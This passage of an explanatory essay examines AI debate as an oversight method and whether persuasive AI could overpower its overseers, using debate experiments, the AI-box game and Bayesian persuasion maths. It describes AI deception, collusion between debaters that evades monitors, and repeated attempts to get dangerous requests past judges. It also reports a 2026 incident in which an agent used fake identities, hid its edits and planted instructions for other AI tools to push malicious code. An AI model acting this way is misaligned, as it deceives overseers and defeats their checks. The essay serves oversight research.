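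When Khan and colleagues tried debates on exam questions and mathematics problems, models arguing for the wrong answer often conceded or pointed out the errors they had put into their own solutions. Changing the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers recommend the QuALITY stories partly because each question has a tempting wrong answer that a model can support with real quotations. They also warn that if the liar always gave up, the judge would be right every time but the method would still be useless.

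A few concessions could distort the results considerably. Suppose the liar concedes in 20% of debates, and the honest debater wins 70% of the others. Researchers would measure an accuracy of 76% and conclude that *d* is 200. But *d* would be only 147 against an equally skilled liar that never conceded.

Human debaters haven't had this training, and the honest side still won 84% of the debates in the study by Michael and colleagues. This suggests that the honest side's advantage on the stories is not just a side effect of how developers train AI. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the human liars may also have missed stronger strategies or given up too easily.

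Arnesen and colleagues give another partial answer. Their model argued for the right answer in half of its training debates, so it practiced defending falsehoods as often as truths. Judges still became more accurate. But training a small model to win debates about stories differs greatly from having a capable model that deceives people for its own purposes. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit deceptive models.

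Honesty training could also partly explain the finding in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) that models argue better for what they believe. The researchers considered this training useful because it gave them models that stated beliefs and could still argue against them without being trained to lie. But a model that has learned to avoid insincerity may be worse at insincere arguments than one that has practised them.

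### From stories to harder questions

Most of the strong results also come from debates about stories that the judge couldn't read, where the honest side could win by finding the right quotation. Khan and colleagues tried debate without this advantage. When GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge, debate was less accurate than GPT-4 answering alone on nine of ten question sets. The exception was a test of common misconceptions. They also had GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, and found no improvement over Claude 2 answering alone.

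They suspected that Claude 2 could not reason well enough to use the arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models. Later work partly supports this suspicion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found clear gains for three of five judges on programming tasks and puzzles where nothing was hidden from the judges. So debate can work without quotations, as long as the judge can check the critic's claims.

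Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to have their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They also recognise that a more capable model may know things it cannot easily cite and no tool can easily verify. On such questions, *d* could be much smaller than 346. Michael and colleagues similarly doubt that results about access to a text will carry over to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in reasoning and persuasion.

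### When the average hides the danger

Even on a single kind of task, the honest debater can have a high average win rate but usually lose on some questions. Suppose the honest debater wins 95% of debates on nine-tenths of the questions and 25% on the remaining tenth. The average is 88%, the same as in Khan and colleagues' experiment with human judges. But a liar who could choose the question would win 75% of the time against an equally skilled opponent.

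With a 346-point lead, the same liar would win about 96% of debates on the difficult tenth of questions. But it would win only about 35% of debates across the full set, compared with 50% under the simple model, because the easier questions are very hard to lie about. Using one value of *d* for every question can therefore overstate how dangerous a capable liar is on average and understate the danger on the questions that suit it best.

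Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 either a true or a false belief about each topic and had it judge debates. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 51.5% to 52.5%, but only because a gain among judges with true beliefs almost exactly offset a drop from 16.7% to 5.6% among those with false beliefs.

In training, developers choose the questions, so they can test each kind separately and leave out the kinds that judges do badly on. This protection is weaker once an AI does real work. A model that writes software or plans research influences which questions its overseers have to ask, and may be able to steer the overseers towards the difficult tenth of questions.

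The age of the models adds to the uncertainty. The experiments that best measured debater skill used models from 2023 and 2024, and Engels and colleagues ran theirs in early 2025. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable debater, but tested only one level of skill, and developers have since released stronger models. Researchers can repeat the experiments with each new generation, and a stable *d* over several would be much better evidence than a single value from GPT-4-Turbo. For now, results from different generations come from different tasks, so they don't show whether *d* is rising or falling.

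### Giving the honest side an equal

Developers may be able to avoid debates between unequal debaters, which is the best reply to the arithmetic about them. Anyone who can run a highly capable model can usually run a second copy of it, so *t* rises with *f* and the liar never gets a lead. The copy doesn't need to be honest by nature. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the critic was the same model as the solver, and it had a reason to expose false solutions even if its only goal was to win.

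There is a strong argument for matched debate, but two copies of a model do not always start with the same knowledge. A model that spent a week writing a program may know where it hid a flaw, while a new copy has never seen the program. Developers could narrow this gap by giving the copy the first model's notes and plenty of time. The theory of doubly-efficient debate also describes conditions under which the honest side can win with far less computing power than the liar. But if the flaw is in an obfuscated argument, even an equally capable copy may be unable to find it.

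A copy may also share the liar's aims. Engels and colleagues point out that their version of debate assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced models might work together to deceive the judge. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), researchers have seen AI agents collude without anyone asking them to, including agents that review each other's work.

The rules of debate work against collusion, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A critic could still collude by not mentioning a hidden flaw it has detected. In the kind of training that Kenton and colleagues used, the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and those that win more votes from the judge earn more reward. If one of them exposes the flaw convincingly, training will favour it over critiques that omit the flaw. But if the model never exposes the flaw, training can't reinforce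 doing so. After training, a model may also pursue an aim it shares with its opponent at the expense of winning a particular debate.

Detecting collusion from models' internal activity is still difficult. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* found that published monitors of this activity could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that had received the same instruction and refused. The paper's best monitor separated them perfectly, scoring 1.00, but mostly by detecting the instruction. Without that clue, its score fell to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

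Developers could instead use a different model as the opponent, perhaps an older one that they have more reason to trust. It would be less likely to share the liar's aims, but probably also less skilled. In the Elo model, if developers want the trusted model to win at least 75% of the time, it can be at most 155 points behind the liar when *d* is 346, and only 9 points behind when *d* is 200. If *d* is 53, even an equally skilled opponent would not win often enough. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, by comparison, a GPT-4-Turbo debater was 201 points ahead of one using GPT-3.5-Turbo.

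## Would greater persuasive skill give an AI decisive power over its overseers?

When a liar outargues a weaker opponent, the judge reaches a false verdict, and what the liar gains depends on what the judge controls. If the volunteer in the lease example rules wrongly, one tenant pays a penalty. An engineer who wrongly accepts that an AI's code is safe may let it run on a company's computers, though a second engineer might have to approve it first, or someone might be able to undo the damage. An AI could gain decisive power by persuasion only if it convinced people with enough authority, got past whoever checks their decisions, and used the result to do something nobody could reverse.

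### Why talking might be enough

Yudkowsky's AI-box argument concerns the most direct way for an AI to gain power, which is to persuade the one person who can release it. This gatekeeper talks to the AI only through text. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would make the gatekeeper want to release it, in reply to people who trust this arrangement because they expect they could always say no. He tested this in 2002 by playing the AI in two online conversations of at least two hours each, with gatekeepers who would receive $10 and $20 if they held out. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he reports that he won the first game.

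The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine how Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers to let him out, and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one of those games. These games suggest that some people overestimate their resistance to persuasion, even by a human. But gatekeepers who gave in lost only a few dollars and did not release a real AI.

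The rules that Yudkowsky later wrote for the game also remove most of the protections an organisation could provide. The gatekeeper cannot consult friends or refer the decision to a committee. The person playing the AI decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game immediately skips ahead a week. Yudkowsky suggested variants with several gatekeepers who could tell each other when the AI approached them privately. Without these changes, the game is evidence only about a lone gatekeeper who can't independently check the AI's claims.

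Beth Barnes, who helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, describes a slower route in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She doubts that a short conversation with someone we distrust can easily change how we act, because evolution should have removed the easiest ways to manipulate people. She thinks time is the main limit on persuaders today. A spouse or close friend has years to influence someone, and an AI companion or assistant could have years with millions of people at once.

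An assistant that was reliably right about things its users could check would also earn their trust on things they couldn't check. It wouldn't need to convince them permanently if they came back before the effect wore off. The fading that researchers measured after single conversations would therefore matter much less for an AI that people consult every day.

Barnes also pointed out that persuasion is easy to train for, because a developer can ask people what they believe after a conversation. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Even so, she put the chance of "highly competent persuasion" at only 15%, and called her numbers "very made-up". She was referring to an AI that about half of people would come to trust above other sources, despite a warning that it might be lying. The 15% was the chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort,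 such an AI would be possible at least a year before AIs that can plan over long periods.

### Why intelligence might not bring power

Katja Grace argues in an essay for AI Impacts that intelligence is only one of many advantages in a struggle for power. People with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which falls far short of domination. Elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than average. Money, allies, legal rights and a good reputation also bring power, and an AI might have none of them.

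Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an ordinary person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person gets most of their power from society. If AIs could not own property, vote or hold office, they might remain weak no matter how clever they were.

The difficulty with this argument is that people grant most of these advantages to each other, so a persuasive AI could get people to grant them to it too. Grace recognises this in one future she imagines, where people deny AIs money and rights but can't stop them from talking. There is a constant risk that someone will hand the AIs power after hearing moving claims that they are an oppressed minority. The main safeguard is that people widely understand what the AIs want. Her argument therefore relies on people staying suspicious, and years of good service from an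 assistant like the one Barnes describes could wear that suspicion down.

Grace also expects distrust of AI to keep people in some important jobs. If an AI agent were only slightly better than a person with good software, an employer might prefer the person. A reader commenting on the essay replies that if AIs are better than people, two AIs working together should outperform a person with one AI, and would communicate faster. In that case, competition could displace human overseers without any AI having to deceive them.

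### A limit that cleverness cannot overcome

Both sides of this dispute rely on guesses about human psychology. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves an exact limit on how far an ideally rational judge can be persuaded. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and a judge wants only to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report the outcome honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

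Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation revealed the whole truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. In 100 cases, it would return "guilty" for 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. Each of these 60 defendants has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

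No other investigation would get more convictions. A rational judge's beliefs can rise in some cases and fall in others, but across all cases they must still average 30%. If she convicts in a share *q* of cases, and her belief in guilt is at least 50% in each of them, then

0.5*q* ≤ 0.3, so *q* ≤ 0.6.

More generally, if the judge starts with a belief *p* and acts only at a higher belief *t*, a persuader can get the desired action in at most *p*/*t* of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the persuader would gain no more than in this game from any other form of communication with the same rational judge, even one that allowed concealing or distorting information. So the 60% cap applies to a superintelligent prosecutor as well as an ordinary one, even if nobody argues for the defence.

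The cap can also be expressed as the rate at which a judge accepts false claims. For an overseer who approves an AI's claims at a confidence of at least *t*, that rate is at most

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)].

| Judge's starting belief | Confidence needed to approve | Most claims approved | Most false claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 11% |
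| 50% | 99% | 51% | 1% |

There is no limit for a judge who starts undecided and approves any claim that seems at least as likely as not to be true. The limit becomes strict when the judge demands high confidence, but she may then have to reject true claims that nobody can support with strong enough evidence.

The prosecutor's success also doesn't make the judge less accurate overall. She correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is right in 70 of 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without listening. A rational judge who understands the persuader can waste time by listening, but her decisions don't get worse on average.

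### What happens when the judge misunderstands the persuader

The proof assumes that the judge knows how the persuader chooses what to tell her. Suppose she believes the investigation returns "guilty" for only 10% of innocent defendants. When she hears "guilty", her belief rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%.

If the investigation actually returns "guilty" for everyone, the judge will convict all 100 defendants, 70 of whom are innocent, because she reasoned correctly from a false belief about the persuader.

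The overseer might have made this mistake for good reasons. If an AI reported honestly whenever someone could check, she would see an excellent record and could reasonably infer a low error rate. But the record would look the same if the AI lied only when nobody could check. She may also not be intelligent enough to work out the strategy of a much more intelligent persuader.

The model also assumes that the judge knows every possible state of the world and how likely each one is. *Bayesian persuasion*, a forum discussion of what the model implies for persuasive AI, includes the objection that listing these states would be practically impossible in most cases. For example, an overseer can't assign a sensible probability to a kind of sabotage nobody has thought of.

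Poor reasoning can remove the limit on persuasion even if the judge understands each piece of evidence. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) proved that a persuader who can send unlimited signals can make a listener believe whatever the persuader wants, if the listener fails to notice that pieces of evidence may be connected.

For example, suppose a report returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 91% of innocent ones. One copy is almost worthless, raising the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to only 32%. But if the prosecutor presents nine copies as the work of nine laboratories, and the judge treats them as independent, her belief passes 50% and she convicts. She would then convict about 94% of all defendants, far above the 60% cap. An AI that can write any number of reviews, studies and expert opinions could easily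 produce such copies and make them look different from each other.

### Adding someone who wants the opposite verdict

A prosecutor who faces a competing persuader no longer controls everything the judge learns. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) extended their model to several persuaders, who each choose an investigation. Each can add to what the judge learns but can't remove what the others have revealed.

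Suppose the prosecutor faces a defence lawyer. If the first investigation leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt, she will convict, so a further investigation that separates the innocent from the guilty can only help the defence. If she is leaning towards acquittal but is not certain, the prosecutor gains by revealing more. One side always has a reason to add information until the judge is certain, so the only stable outcome is that she learns the whole truth. The same holds for other zero-sum contests if the persuaders' payoffs change sharply enough with the judge's beliefs. Gentzkow and Kamenica also prove that more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative.

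This is the economic counterpart of the theorems about debate, and it has similar weaknesses. It assumes that every persuader can run any investigation at no cost and that the judge knows which ones they ran. But a defence lawyer can't order a revealing test without knowing it exists, and an honest AI facing a much more capable liar might be in the same position.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found strong support for the original model in a laboratory experiment with one persuader. Persuaders used noisy evidence, and listeners followed their suggestions. When two competing persuaders took turns, they revealed more in total than the single persuader had. But in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that an additional persuader can leave the listener worse off when revealing evidence is costly, because each persuader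 may reveal less when others are also providing information.

### One success in fifty attempts

Human judges reached the wrong verdict in 12% of the story debates with GPT-4-Turbo. At that rate, an AI that made 50 independent attempts to get a dangerous request approved, each before a single judge, would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once.

If five judges with independent errors voted on each request, the chance that at least three of them would be wrong is

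10(0.12)³(0.88)² + 5(0.12)⁴(0.88) + (0.12)⁵ ≈ 1.4%.

But the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0143)⁵⁰, or about 51%. The overseers would need fifteen independent judges for every decision to bring that chance below 1%.

These figures assume independent errors. Suppose each judge still errs 12% of the time, but 2% of claims fool every judge. A panel of five would then be wrong about 2.9% of the time, and an AI making 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. With a thousand judges, the chance would still be about 64%. An AI that could recognise the claims that fool everyone would need only one attempt.

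The arithmetic also assumes that failed attempts carry no risk for the AI. If each failure had a 10% chance of exposing the AI and ending its access, an AI facing the panel of five independent judges would succeed before being caught only about 13% of the time, however many attempts it planned. Against a single judge, it would still succeed 58% of the time. Investigating rejected requests can therefore protect overseers as much as judging each request more accurately, provided the overseers can tell an attack from an honest mistake.

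### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a stranger to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the attempt the following month. Its researchers had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs with seven models (*Incident Report*, 2026). They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

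One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, decided to attack through a real open-source project and submitted a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

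Several people vouching for a change would normally be better evidence than one, but the fake identities, like the nine copied laboratory reports, all came from the same source. The agent also tried to bypass human judgement by planting instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not complete the challenge within the rules, but the same behaviour appeared in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

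The incident shows that a current model can attempt this kind of deception without anyone asking for it, but it is almost no evidence of how often such attempts would work. Even if 90% of them succeeded, one in ten would end in a refusal like this one. The maintainer could also read the code and owed nothing to the strangers who recommended it. An overseer inside an AI company might receive code too complex to follow, from an assistant that had been useful for months.

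According to the technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might behave differently with someone it knew to be real. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. An agent that failed with one maintainer could approach others, and would need only one to agree.

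### The cost of refusing to listen

The maintainer could decline without out-arguing the agent. Yudkowsky's rules also let the gatekeeper refuse, with or without a reason, and some gatekeepers have still given in. But an overseer doesn't need to be as clever as the AI to refuse, and people may already use this defence widely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* opens by suggesting that, for most people, taking arguments at face value may already be "a security vulnerability", which would explain why they dismiss impressive arguments out of hand.

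How much a judge loses by refusing to listen depends on how often the adviser is honest. Suppose the judge from the earlier example doesn't know whether her adviser is honest. An honest adviser tells the truth, and a dishonest one always says "guilty". If she ignores the adviser and acquits everyone, she is right 70% of the time. If she always follows the advice, she is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7*h*, where *h* is the probability that the adviser is honest. Following the advice is better when *h* is above about 57%. If *h* is 90%, she is right 93% of the time, so refusing to listen lowers her accuracy by 23 percentage points.

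That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even if the adviser were 99% likely to be honest, refusing advice would be the better choice when a wrongful conviction is more than about 43 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. An overseer deciding whether to give an AI permanent control of something important may well face stakes that unequal. For an ordinary programming task, though, refusing all advice would mean losing most of the benefit of having a capable AI.

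Barnes worries that habitual refusal could harm society. People who feared manipulation by unfamiliar AIs might let themselves and their children see only material that matched their existing beliefs. Groups could then become isolated from each other, less able to cooperate, and unable to discover that they were wrong.

Overseers can avoid some of these drawbacks by refusing more selectively. They could decide in advance what evidence a decision requires and accept no argument in its place. For example, a software maintainer might accept a stranger's code only after an established colleague has read it, however many people recommend it. The AI could still explain its work and point out problems, but its eloquence would not count towards approval. Overseers would also need to protect the rule from the AI's arguments for changing it, perhaps by leaving that decision to people who don't talk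 to the AI.

Such rules work best when someone can specify the necessary evidence beforehand. Nobody yet knows exactly what evidence would show that a new kind of AI system is safe to release, and the people deciding may need an AI's arguments to work out which tests to require.
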